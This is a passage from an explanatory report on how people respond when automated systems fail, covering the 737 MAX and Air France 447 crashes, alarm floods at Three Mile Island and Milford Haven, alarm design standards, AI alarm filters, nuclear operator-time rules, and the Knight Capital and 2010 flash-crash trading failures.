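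The crew took much longer than three seconds to cut out the trim. KNKT's account places the warning about the dive before the captain's urgent radio call at 14:25:46. The crew cut out the trim at 14:28:08, at least two minutes and 22 seconds after the warning if the account is in chronological order. The captain then turned the trim switches back on, saw the problem return and cut out the trim again. The stick shaker continued for the whole flight, about 96 minutes. The captain later recalled that its noise made communication difficult and that he felt panic. His report to the engineers mentioned neither the stick shaker nor the switches.

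On the accident flight, MCAS first activated just under two minutes after take-off and ran for about ten seconds. The captain first trimmed the nose back up about 11 seconds after it started. The crew then extended the flaps again, which gave them some relief from MCAS, but later retracted them. Over the next four minutes or so, MCAS activated 17 times, about once every 16 seconds, for an average of 4.5 seconds each time. The captain kept trimming the nose back up.

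He had therefore learned to counter MCAS almost as quickly as Boeing had assumed. But he did not recognise the repeated movement as a runaway stabiliser, so he never cut out the stabiliser trim. Boeing had treated countering the movement and recognising its cause as nearly the same task. Countering it may even have made the cause harder for him to recognise, because each correction restored control only briefly before he had to respond to the next activation.

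The first officer was busy with a different problem, the faulty speed readings. The captain had called for the memorised steps for unreliable airspeed, but the first officer took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find the checklist and begin reading it. As he read, air traffic control kept giving the crew new headings. The checklist did not address the trim that was pushing the nose down.

MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few activations. The first activation had moved the trim by 2.3 units in ten seconds. The captain had been holding the trim at about 5.6 units. At that rate, two full activations without correction would have moved it to 1, far towards nose-down.

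The pilots of Ethiopian 302 had more information than the Lion Air pilots. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had issued an emergency directive that described the symptoms and told pilots to use the cut-out switches and leave them off. The captain first trimmed against MCAS about 12 seconds after it started. After MCAS activated a second time, the crew discussed the switches and used them.

That stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the electric trim while the nose was still too low. The pilots had to keep pulling on the column, and according to KNKT's summary of the preliminary Ethiopian findings, they could not trim by hand either. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder logged two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests someone had turned the switches back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again, and the aircraft pitched down.

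### Abrupt handover and continued interference

At first, the Airbus pilots needed to do little except hold the aircraft steady, whereas the Boeing pilots needed to act decisively because the automation undid their corrections every few seconds. A general instruction such as "stay calm and fly the aircraft" would therefore have helped the Air France crew more than the Boeing crews. Lion Air's captain was flying the aircraft, but he also had to counteract software that his manual did not mention.

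MCAS also doesn't fit the usual picture of a handover, because it issued no takeover request and the pilots already had manual control. The failure was silent in that nothing identified MCAS as the source of the trouble, even though the cockpit was full of other alerts. On Air France 447, by contrast, the crew initially got a clear alert that the autopilot had disconnected, but no explanation of why.

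Still, the NTSB saw an important similarity in how a sensor fault spread through each aircraft's connected systems, setting off alerts for each system's problem that did not identify the common cause. The pilots had to work out the cause from its effects while flying. Extra time helped less than it might have because they kept having to respond to new alerts and aircraft movements.

### Were these chiefly training failures?

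Some investigators attribute much of the responsibility to the pilots' training. The case is strongest for Air France 447, whose co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. Modest control inputs at the start would probably have kept the aircraft safe. An internal Air France review had already found that some long-haul pilots had poor flying skills and weak general knowledge. For Lion Air 610, DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) lists poor pilot training among the main contributors. The previous evening's crew had survived the same failure.

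The NTSB later made a similar argument about Ethiopian 302. In 2022 it accepted that MCAS had pushed the nose down, but objected that Ethiopia's draft final report had neglected the crew's performance. It said the pilots could have recovered by using existing procedures. The FAA's directive, for example, had noted that pilots could use electric trim to relieve the force on the control column before switching the trim off.

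But pilots can't train for a system they haven't been told about. Euronews (2019) reports the Indonesian finding that Lion Air's pilots had never learned how to respond quickly to MCAS malfunctions. Of the three crews that faced one, the only crew to survive had a third pilot in the cockpit and still took minutes to work out how to respond. The NTSB found that none of the three responded as Boeing had assumed. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, as telling reporters that the accident crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they would".

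Training can only partly address the problems seen on Air France 447. The BEA wrote that blocked probes and similar faults can produce too many combinations of symptoms for pilots to practise them all. It recommended exercises that include surprise, as well as clearer alerts and a review of the stall warning.

Air France 447 was more of a training failure than the Boeing 737 MAX crashes were. More practice at high altitude could have addressed the Air France crew's central mistake. In the MAX, engineers could remove much of the danger by making the software compare two sensors already on board. It makes little sense to train every crew to counter a malfunction within seconds when a design change can prevent it.

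### What has changed

Within two weeks of the crash, Air France replaced the type of Pitot probe involved. That summer, it added simulator sessions on unreliable airspeed, flying in alternate law at high altitude, and approaching a stall. Since 2016, regulators have required European airlines to train pilots to prevent and recover from loss of control. Since 2019, they have required US airlines to include full stalls in simulator training. Both requirements still applied in 2025.

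Changes to alerts have been slower. The BEA recommended that European regulators study a dedicated warning for cases where the computers detect a fault such as conflicting speed readings. According to the NTSB, the response was rated "partially adequate", and the recommendation was closed in February 2019, a month before the Ethiopian crash.

Regulators grounded the 737 MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not activate if they disagree significantly. It activates only once for each genuine rise in the angle of attack, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column. The system no longer depends on a pilot recognising a repeated malfunction within seconds. MAX pilots must also train in a simulator.

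The assumptions behind certification are harder to fix. In 2002, a joint study by the FAA and industry found no satisfactory way to assess how likely pilots were to make mistakes with a given design. In 2019, the NTSB called for validated methods for testing how pilots respond when all the relevant alerts are present. It also asked the FAA to apply the lesson to other airliners and to require systems that show pilots which action is most urgent.

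Simulator tests by expert pilots may not reveal how hard a failure is to diagnose. After Air France 447, European test pilots tried multiple blocked probes in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the earlier severity rating of "major", the same category Boeing had given MCAS. But test pilots evaluating a named failure already know the diagnosis, which the Air France crew never reached.

In 2020, the US Congress set a deadline after which new airliners would need a modern crew-alerting system. In 2022, it exempted the 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10, provided that Boeing add another check on the angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings. Boeing must also add both features to MAX aircraft already in service. At the end of 2025, the two models were still awaiting certification.

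## Control rooms: alarm floods and the minutes allowed for operator action

The 737 MAX pilots had to make sense of several conflicting cockpit alerts while they fought to keep the nose up. Operators in the control room of a power station or refinery often have much longer before anything irreversible happens, but they can get hundreds of alarms in a few minutes. An alarm flood, in which alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and answer them, can use up that extra time. Alarm floods hampered operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in 1994.

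Engineers have since set limits on how many alarms an operator should get. Many nuclear regulators also bar plant designers from counting on operators to act in the first minutes of an accident, often the first 30.

### Three Mile Island: a valve that looked closed

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, was running at 97 percent power at 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979 when the pumps feeding water to its steam generators stopped. Without that water, the steam generators could no longer remove enough heat from the reactor's cooling water, so its temperature and pressure rose. A relief valve opened as designed to lower the pressure, but then stuck open.

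| Time after the pumps stopped | Plant | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| 8 s | Reactor shuts down automatically | |
| 13 s | Relief valve fails to close; cooling water keeps escaping | Start a pump to add water |
| 14 s | | See that the emergency pumps are running, but miss two lights showing that valves block their flow |
| 2 min | Two high-pressure pumps start automatically and add about 3,800 litres a minute | |
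| About 4.5 min | | Stop one pump and cut the total flow to less than a tenth |
| 5.5 min | Cooling water starts to turn to steam | |
| 8 min | | Find and open the blocked valves |
| About 10 min | Alarm for water on the floor of the reactor building | |
| 2 h 22 min | | Close a backup valve, which stops the leak |

A light on the control panel had led the operators to believe that the relief valve was shut. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, not that the valve had closed. The water level reading was also misleading. Steam forming in the reactor pushed water up into the tank where the operators read the level, so the reading rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators had learned never to let the system fill completely, so they cut the flow of emergency water.

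More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. One operator, Craig Faust, later said he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel". The printer that logged the alarms fell more than an hour behind and jammed at one point. Some of the most relevant indicators were on the back of the control panel.

At Three Mile Island, the first evidence of damaged fuel came about two hours in, so the accident was not strictly a fast failure. But the operators made their most harmful decision, to cut the flow of emergency water, within five minutes, while alarms were still flooding in. According to the President's Commission, the core would have escaped damage if they had left the water running, even with the valve stuck open.

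It is hard to say how much the alarms contributed, since the operators also had a misleading light, poor procedures and inadequate training. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had also cut back emergency water after a relief valve stuck open. They closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was at only 9 percent power, so the mistake did no serious harm. Neither the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, nor the US regulator told other plants what their operators should do in that situation. The engineering firm that designed the control room at Three Mile Island had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it.

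### Milford Haven: 275 alarms in 11 minutes

The refinery accident in Wales began with a thunderstorm on the morning of 24 July 1994. Lightning started a fire in one unit and disturbed several others. The operators kept the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, running for about five hours. During that time a valve at the outlet of one column was shut, although the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up, overflowed into the pipes leading to the flare and broke one of them. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people and causing around £48 million of damage.

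Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated the explosion. In the last 11 minutes before it, the two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. If they had split the alarms evenly, each would have had less than 5 seconds per alarm. The alarm priorities were little help because the control system classed 87 percent of its 2,040 alarms as high priority.

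By then the accident had been developing for hours, so the final flood can't explain why the operators had not shut the unit down earlier. HSE also criticised displays that did not show the overall state of the process and training that did not prepare operators for a long upset. It recommended limiting alarms to the number operators can monitor effectively, making safety-critical alarms stand out, and not relying on an operator's response to an alarm as the plant's last protection.

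### What deserves an alarm

After Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to review their control room designs, including their alarms. Refineries and chemical plants got their main guide in 1999 from EEMUA, a British-based association of industrial equipment users. That guide, *Alarm Systems* (EEMUA 191), is now in its fourth edition (2024). The American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 are aligned with it, according to PECM's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods*.

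All this guidance requires an alarm to call for a response. A message that a pump has started normally may belong in a log, but it should not sound a buzzer. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* adds that each alarm must have a defined response and that the operator must have enough time to carry it out before the situation gets worse.

Even the faster alarm on the solvent tank that overflows in 20 seconds gives the operator only 11 seconds to respond. If an engineer had to justify that alarm and write down the response time, it would be obvious that the alarm depends on an operator who is sitting at the right screen and doing nothing else.

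This process of checking and justifying every alarm is called rationalisation. A team asks what could cause the alarm, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long they have. The team then sets the alarm's priority, usually based on the severity of the consequences and the time available. The operator's screen can show the same information, so a person who has never seen the alarm before doesn't have to work out the response from scratch.

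IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), guidance from a chemical engineers' institution, collects the targets from these standards:

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Most alarms in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Less than 1% | More than 2.5% |
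| Alarms left standing for a long time, such as a day | Fewer than 5 | More than 20 |
| Priorities of alarms that sound | About 80% low, 15% medium, 5% high | |

An average of one alarm every ten minutes gives an operator time to assess the problem, correct it and see the process recover before the next alarm. A flood begins when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. At Milford Haven, the rate was equivalent to 125 alarms per operator in ten minutes, over 12 times the threshold for a flood to begin.

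Even ten alarms in ten minutes may be too many for an operator who is also adjusting the process. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management*, a forum post, mentions a study in which operators were overloaded if they answered 20 alarms an hour (about three every ten minutes) and made more than 14 control adjustments. The post does not identify the study, so the figure is a rough indication at best.

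Averages can also hide floods. A plant with 144 alarms a day meets the target of one every ten minutes, but if they all come in the same hour, the operator gets 24 every ten minutes, just when the plant is in trouble. The standards therefore measure upsets separately. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* gives EEMUA's benchmark as fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

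Many plants have missed these targets by a wide margin. Human Factors 101 quotes an account of an Esso site where investigators counted 8,500 alarms in one 12-hour shift, about 12 a minute. To follow EEMUA's recommendations, plants may have to cut their alarms by a factor of ten, and the Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) says that organisations struggle to do this without leaving operators less aware of what is happening.

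### Suppressing and grouping alarms

One fault can set off dozens of alarms. If a cooling pump stops, alarms may soon sound for low flow, low pressure and rising temperatures in everything the pump was cooling. Each alarm is correct, but the operator needs to know that the pump has stopped.

Designers can group these alarms into one alarm for the pump. They can also highlight the alarm that came first, because it is often closest to the cause. When a temperature passes its "high" limit and then its "very high" limit, the second alarm can replace the first. The system can suppress a low-flow alarm while the pump is off for maintenance, or hold back less important alarms during an alarm flood.

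Operators can shelve a nuisance alarm, which hides it for a limited time. The time limit matters because an operator may forget a hidden alarm, and a real fault would then become a silent failure. At Three Mile Island, a yellow maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that showed closed valves on the emergency water lines.

*Principles for alarm systems design*, a Norwegian guideline, adds a safeguard called key alarms, a selection of important alarms that the system presents separately so that operators can still use them during an overload. They must include all important safety alarms. Key alarms are useful because suppression rules depend on engineers having foreseen the upset. If two unrelated faults occur together, a rule written for one could hide evidence of the other.

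### Why most alarms can be false

Better grouping doesn't help if most alarms are false, as they would be for a car that tries to predict its own rare mistakes. The same arithmetic applies in a control room. Suppose that a system makes 10,000 checks, and in 10 of them there is a real fault. It detects 99 percent of real faults and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of the other checks. On average it gives

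10 × 0.99 = 9.9 real alarms and 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 false ones.

That is about 110 alarms, of which 9 percent are real. Someone who hears that the system is "99 percent accurate" might expect nearly all of them to be real.

Improving detection would barely help, because a system that caught all 10 faults would still give 100 false alarms. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would leave about 10 false alarms, so half of all alarms would be real. The problem is harder in a more reliable plant. If faults were ten times rarer, at one in 10,000 checks, only 1 percent of the original system's alarms would be real.

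Engineers often deal with this by combining sensors. The table assumes that each sensor has the error rates above and that the sensors make mistakes independently:

| Rule for sounding the alarm | Faults missed, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.1 | 100 | 9% |
| Either of two sensors | 0.001 | 199 | 5% |
| Both of two sensors | 0.2 | 1 | 91% |
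| Any two of three sensors | 0.003 | 3 | 77% |

Requiring two of three sensors to agree reduces both kinds of error, which is why it is common in nuclear plants and other safety systems. But sensors often fail together. Ice blocked more than one of Air France 447's speed probes, and three identical level sensors may all clog with the same sludge. The benefit can then be far smaller than the figures in the table.

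### How many false alarms are worth it?

With a given set of sensors, the designer still has to choose a threshold that balances missed faults against false alarms. In the simplest analysis, an alarm is worth sounding if the probability of a fault, *p*, satisfies

*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss).

If a missed fault does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the system should sound an alarm whenever the probability of a fault exceeds about 0.1 percent. Nearly all of its alarms could then be false even though the designer chose the right threshold.

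This analysis wrongly treats the operator's response as fixed. People who hear many false alarms may respond less often or more slowly to all alarms, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested this in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*. Participants worked on another task while alarms sounded, and the researchers told them what share of the alarms would be real. About 90 percent of participants roughly matched their response rate to that share, so if a quarter of the alarms were real, they responded to around a quarter. Most of the others responded to all or none.

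This can make the less sensitive of two alarm systems the better choice. If operators respond to 9 percent of the alarms from the original system, they will catch only about 0.9 of the 10 real faults. A less sensitive system might detect only 90 percent of faults but give false alarms in just 0.1 percent of healthy checks. About 47 percent of its alarms would be real, and operators who responded to 47 percent of them would catch 4.3 faults. That is almost five times as many as with the original system, even though the second system fails to detect ten times as many faults. The example assumes that operators can't tell real alarms from false ones, whereas a trained operator would often check other instruments first.

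Professionals do not always react like the participants in that experiment. In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens and colleagues (2009) analysed 495 alerts that warned American air traffic controllers of possible collisions. Almost half were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but showed no sign of ignoring real ones or responding more slowly. They had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. These controllers were already following the traffic on their screens, so they could judge an alert against what they knew. This is harder for an operator who first learns of a problem from the alarm.

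At Three Mile Island, the operators dismissed a true warning because it resembled a familiar false one. Under one of their procedures, a temperature of 200°F (93°C) in the pipe below the relief valve indicated that the valve was open. But that pipe was often hot because one of the valves above it leaked slightly, and the shift supervisor remembered readings just over 200°F in normal operation. When the temperature reached 285°F (141°C) during the accident, the crew thought the heat was left over from when the valve had first opened.

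### Alarms that show likelihood

An ordinary alarm is either on or off, so the operator can't tell a near-certain fault from an unlikely one. A likelihood alarm has several levels that show how probable the fault is. The system has usually calculated this probability already, but an ordinary alarm reduces it to an on-or-off signal.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested the idea in *Likelihood alarm displays*. Participants kept a moving target aligned while checking a display of numbers for signs of a problem. An automatic monitor indicated how likely a problem was, by colour or synthetic voice. The extra levels of likelihood helped people divide their attention between the two tasks and make better decisions, without necessarily adding to their mental load.

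*Supporting attention allocation in multitask environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared a likelihood alarm with an ordinary one. Participants trusted the likelihood alarm more, complied with it more often, and did better on both the alarm task and a second task they did at the same time. When they could check the alarms against raw data, they caught more problems with either system, but the checking made them worse at the second task only with the ordinary alarm.

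A likelihood alarm can divide the 110 alarms in the example into groups that deserve different responses. Suppose 20 are red and include 9 of the real faults, while 90 are yellow and include 0.9. Almost half of the red alarms are real, compared with 1 in 100 of the yellow ones. An operator could respond to red alarms at once and check yellow ones when there is time. But if operators learn to ignore yellow alarms completely, they will miss about one detected fault in eleven. The alarm standards also require a defined response to yellow alarms, even if it is only to look at a trend.

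Both experiments used simple laboratory tasks. They support using likelihood alarms to help people divide attention between tasks, but are weaker evidence for using them in a control room where dozens of alarms have a common cause.

### AI that filters alarms

Some chemical plants and hospitals now use AI to sort alarms and pick out the most important ones. These systems can learn which alarms usually occur together, whereas conventional suppression rules must be written in advance for each case. In documented chemical plant deployments, the AI is usually added to the existing control system, and separate emergency shutdown systems that don't depend on the AI act on physical conditions such as pressure.

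An AI filter involves the same trade-off as an alarm. Suppose that it hides 90 percent of the false alarms in the example and wrongly hides 5 percent of the real ones. The operator would then get about 19 alarms instead of 110, and 48 percent of them would be real. If the operator responded as participants did in the experiment by Bliss and colleagues, they would catch about 4.6 faults instead of 0.9. But they would get no alarm for one in 20 of the faults the system detected. Moving doubtful alarms down a list instead of hiding them would preserve most of the benefit and still let the operator find them.

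The filter is also likely to be least accurate in a rare upset, because its training data will contain few examples. Floods are worst during these upsets, so the filter's average accuracy over a quiet year is a poor guide to how it would have performed at Milford Haven. A better test would replay recorded floods, including combinations of faults that the filter has not seen, and count how often it hides or demotes the most important alarm.

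As of 2026, there is little public evidence on these systems. Companies that sell industrial AI report smoother operation and earlier detection of problems, but no study across chemical plants measures how well operators cope when the AI fails. Operators would then face the unfiltered flood of alarms with little recent practice. Plants could test how well they cope by switching the filter off during simulator exercises and comparing the results with those of crews who have never used it.

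### The minutes in which operators do not count

Good alarms shorten the time operators need to respond, but operators still have to notice and understand the problem. Nuclear regulators therefore set a minimum time that a plant's designers must assume operators need to act.

Before a reactor gets a licence, its designers calculate what would happen in a set of accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe. In many countries, this analysis may not count on any operator action in the first minutes, because people need time to respond. If the reactor would suffer unacceptable damage in that period without intervention, an automatic system has to prevent it. Operators may still act during those minutes.

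The best-known American standard is ANSI/ANS-58.8, which the American Nuclear Society published in 1984 and last revised in 2019. It divides the operator's response into time to diagnose the problem and time to carry out the action, and its original editions set minimum values for both. They allowed more time to diagnose rarer and more severe accidents, because operators would have less experience of them, and more time for actions with more steps. If an action was needed before the two times combined had passed, designers could not rely on an operator to perform it manually.

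National rules differ in the length of the period and in when it starts:

- Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom generally use 30 minutes.
- Japan has traditionally used 10 minutes.
- Canada's guidance for new plants gives operators 30 minutes for actions in the control room and an hour for actions elsewhere in the plant. Older Canadian plants generally use 15 and 30 minutes.
- The EPR, a French-German reactor design, also uses 30 minutes in the control room and an hour elsewhere.

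Actions outside the control room get more time because somebody has to walk to a valve, possibly in protective clothing. In Canada, the period starts at the first clear indication that the operators need to act, which is stricter than starting at the first alarm. At Three Mile Island, the first alarm came almost at once, but the crew had no single clear indication that the relief valve was open.

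The chemical industry has a looser version of the rule, which limits how much protection operators can count for rather than excluding them for a fixed time. In Britain, a company may count a basic alarm and the operator's response together as reducing risk by a factor of up to 10, according to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*. Suppose a tank would overflow once every 10 years without protection, and the company's target is once every 10,000 years. The alarm and operator can lower the estimated frequency to once every 100 years at best, so other safeguards must provide the remaining factor of 100. A second alarm for the same operator would add little, because an operator who misses one alarm in a flood will probably miss the other.

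### Time available and time required

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reviews some manual actions case by case instead of applying one fixed period. For example, a plant may want operators to act as the backup if a software error disables its digital protection system. As with fires, the company has to show that the time available exceeds the time required. It estimates the time required by listing each step, including finding the procedure, talking to colleagues and operating the controls. If the margin is less than about 30 minutes, the Commission examines the case more closely, because errors in either estimate could eliminate it.

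The company then has to test the estimate on real crews in a full-scale simulator. Suppose the time available is 25 minutes, and five crews take 11, 12, 14, 17 and 26 minutes. One of the five is too late, even though the average of 16 minutes is 9 minutes under the limit. As with drivers, the slowest responses matter more than the average. Five crews are also too few to show how long an unusually slow crew might take, and the crews in a test know that an accident is coming.

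The comparison can also go out of date. New equipment may add a step, a power increase may leave less time, or the plant may reduce its night shift. The Commission therefore expects companies to check periodically that crews can still meet the required times.

### What the rule costs, and where it fails

Automatic systems are expensive, particularly when they need spare equipment and separate power supplies. They also have to work every time they are needed, so staff must test them regularly. An automatic system that starts by mistake can shut down a plant that is running normally or damage equipment, and each added system makes this more likely. A fixed 30-minute rule requires automation even where an operator could reliably press one button within two minutes.

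For some accidents, however, 30 minutes is too short. The operators at Three Mile Island took 142 minutes to close the backup valve. They might have closed it much sooner if the light had shown the valve's real position, and no rule about time can replace that information. Meeting the limit gives operators a chance to help, but they may still not understand the problem by then.

The rule also protects mainly against operators who do too little. At Three Mile Island, automatic systems shut down the reactor in 8 seconds and started the emergency water in 2 minutes. The operators, misunderstanding what was happening, then overrode them. Preventing operators from switching off safety systems would have saved the core, but would be dangerous when the automation is wrong, as it was on the 737 MAX.

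After the accident, the American nuclear industry rewrote its emergency procedures. The old procedures required operators to identify what had gone wrong before they could choose the right instructions. The new ones start from symptoms, such as falling pressure or cooling water close to boiling, and set conditions that the crew must check before reducing emergency cooling. A crew can therefore keep the core covered while still working out which valve has failed.

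## Automated trading: kill switches and automatic pauses

A stock exchange can usually stop trading for a few minutes with little harm, whereas a reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its operators have to act even when they don't yet understand the problem. Two American failures show how valuable such a stop in trading can be. In 2012, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software sent unwanted orders for 45 minutes. On 6 May 2010, prices collapsed within minutes and began to recover after an automatic pause of five seconds.

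### Knight Capital: a missed server

Knight Capital handled about 10 percent of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes Knight's failure. Knight neither admitted nor denied the order's findings.

Knight's order router split each customer order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, an old function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

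In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting in each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers when copying the new code. Knight did not require a second technician to check.

The programme started on 1 August. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so Knight had almost an hour and a half to find the mistake. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. By the standards refineries use, the emails were log entries, because staff had no defined response to them.

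When the market opened, the eighth server started sending orders without stopping. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Senior staff saw a large position building up at the opening, but their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts, did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they undid the latest change, which is often a sensible first step, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. New orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

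### Fast orders, slow failure

The router made about 1,500 trades a second, far too many for anyone to approve or even read. The failure as a whole was much slower. Knight lost on average

$460 million / 45 minutes = $10.2 million a minute,

or about $170,000 a second. If the loss had built up at a constant rate, a stop would have saved most of the money even after several minutes:

| Router stopped after | Loss | Share of the loss avoided |
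|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | 98% |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | 89% |
| 10 minutes | $102 million | 78% |
| 45 minutes | $460 million | 0% |

The real loss did not grow this evenly, because it depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares. Knight may well have lost less per minute early on, since the attempted fix made the fault worse. In that case, an early stop would have saved even more.

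Knight had no procedure for when technicians should disconnect a faulty system. They didn't need to know which code was wrong to see that the firm was buying shares nobody had ordered. A rule based on that symptom, like the newer nuclear procedures, would have let them stop the router before diagnosing the fault.

Stopping also costs money, because customers' orders go unfilled. Suppose a needless ten-minute stop would have cost Knight $1 million in lost business (an invented figure), while ten more minutes of the fault cost $102 million. By the rule for setting alarm thresholds, stopping was worthwhile if the chance of a real fault exceeded 1 / (1 + 102), or about 1 percent.

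Software could have blocked the orders sooner than any technician. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At the average rate the positions grew, they would have passed the limit in less than a second.

### 6 May 2010: five seconds without trading

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated the 2010 crash together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists their findings, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary.

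Share prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m., a large investor began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures that track the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program sold all the contracts in 20 minutes, though the same investor had once taken more than five hours to sell that many.

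High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very quickly, bought many of the first contracts and then began reselling them, often to each other. This raised trading volume without bringing in new buyers, and the program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. The price fell about 3 percent in four minutes and another 1.7 percent in 15 seconds. Orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1 percent of their level that morning.

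At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. IFM (2011), an educational institute for the financial industry, explains that this safeguard is meant to prevent a cascade of stop-loss orders (instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level). When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to rise, although the investor's program kept selling for several more minutes.

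CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with leading to the recovery. The timing fits, but we can't rule out from a single case that buyers were about to return anyway. Five seconds also gave people very little time to respond. Drivers in simulators need more than half that time just to touch the controls, and a trader had to judge an entire market. Much of the response probably came from software and from people who already had an order in mind.

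### When every firm pauses separately

Trading in individual stocks did not stop. Many firms' trading programs had paused automatically because prices had moved beyond preset limits, so that staff could assess the situation. Staff had to decide whether the prices were real or a data error, whether exchanges would later cancel their trades, and whether a disaster had happened that they hadn't heard about. Many firms offered to trade fewer shares or at worse prices, and a significant number withdrew completely. Some traded by hand but could follow only a few stocks because volume had risen almost tenfold.

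Each pause was a reasonable safe fallback for the firm, but together the pauses removed the buyers from a market that was still open. The only bids left for some sell orders were placeholders of a penny, which firms had entered to meet their duty to quote a price and never expected to honour. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at least 60 percent away from the 2:40 prices, and the exchanges cancelled them that evening. Most prices had recovered by about 3:00.

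The market-wide circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large fall, did not trigger that day. Within weeks, the SEC approved a trial that paused all buying and selling of any S&P 500 stock on all US markets for five minutes if its price had moved 10 percent in the previous five minutes.

### Limits, kill switches and price bands

Exchanges and brokers now have several ways to interrupt trading:

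| Tool | Trigger | Speed | What people decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | Order that breaks a preset limit | Before the order reaches the market | The limits, in advance |
| Firm's kill switch | Staff, or software when a loss or position is too large | At once if automatic | What went wrong and when to restart |
| Exchange's kill switch | Exchange staff or a preset limit | At once if automatic | Whether the firm may trade again |
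| Price band | Order outside the permitted range | Before the trade | Whether to trade within the range |
| Trading pause | Price stuck at the edge of the band | After 15 seconds | Whether the price is right, and what to order when trading resumes |

The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in November 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or appear to be duplicates. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) says that these checks must be automatic whenever an electronic system is involved in carrying out the trade. People still choose the limits, but they do so in advance, when they are not in a hurry, and only the broker may change the limits during the day.

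The rule was already in force when Knight failed. Knight checked customer orders before they reached the router, but it did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Its price check did not apply to orders received before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the failure. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

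A kill switch cancels a firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. One of Knight's trading groups had an automatic switch that shut down some of its strategies when their losses passed a limit, but the router had none. A switch at the exchange can work even when the firm's own systems or staff have failed, but it can stop only the orders sent to that exchange, and Knight's router used several. For futures, the CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* requires exchanges to apply their own pre-trade controls to all electronic orders. Neither a firm's switch nor an exchange's undoes completed trades, so Knight would still have had to sell the shares it had bought.

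Price bands protect the market from extreme trades, whatever their cause. Under the Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan, which the SEC approved in 2012, software calculates a share's average price over the previous five minutes and blocks trades too far from it. For most large companies' shares, the band is 5 percent above or below the average. If the average is $25, trades must take place between $23.75 and $26.25.

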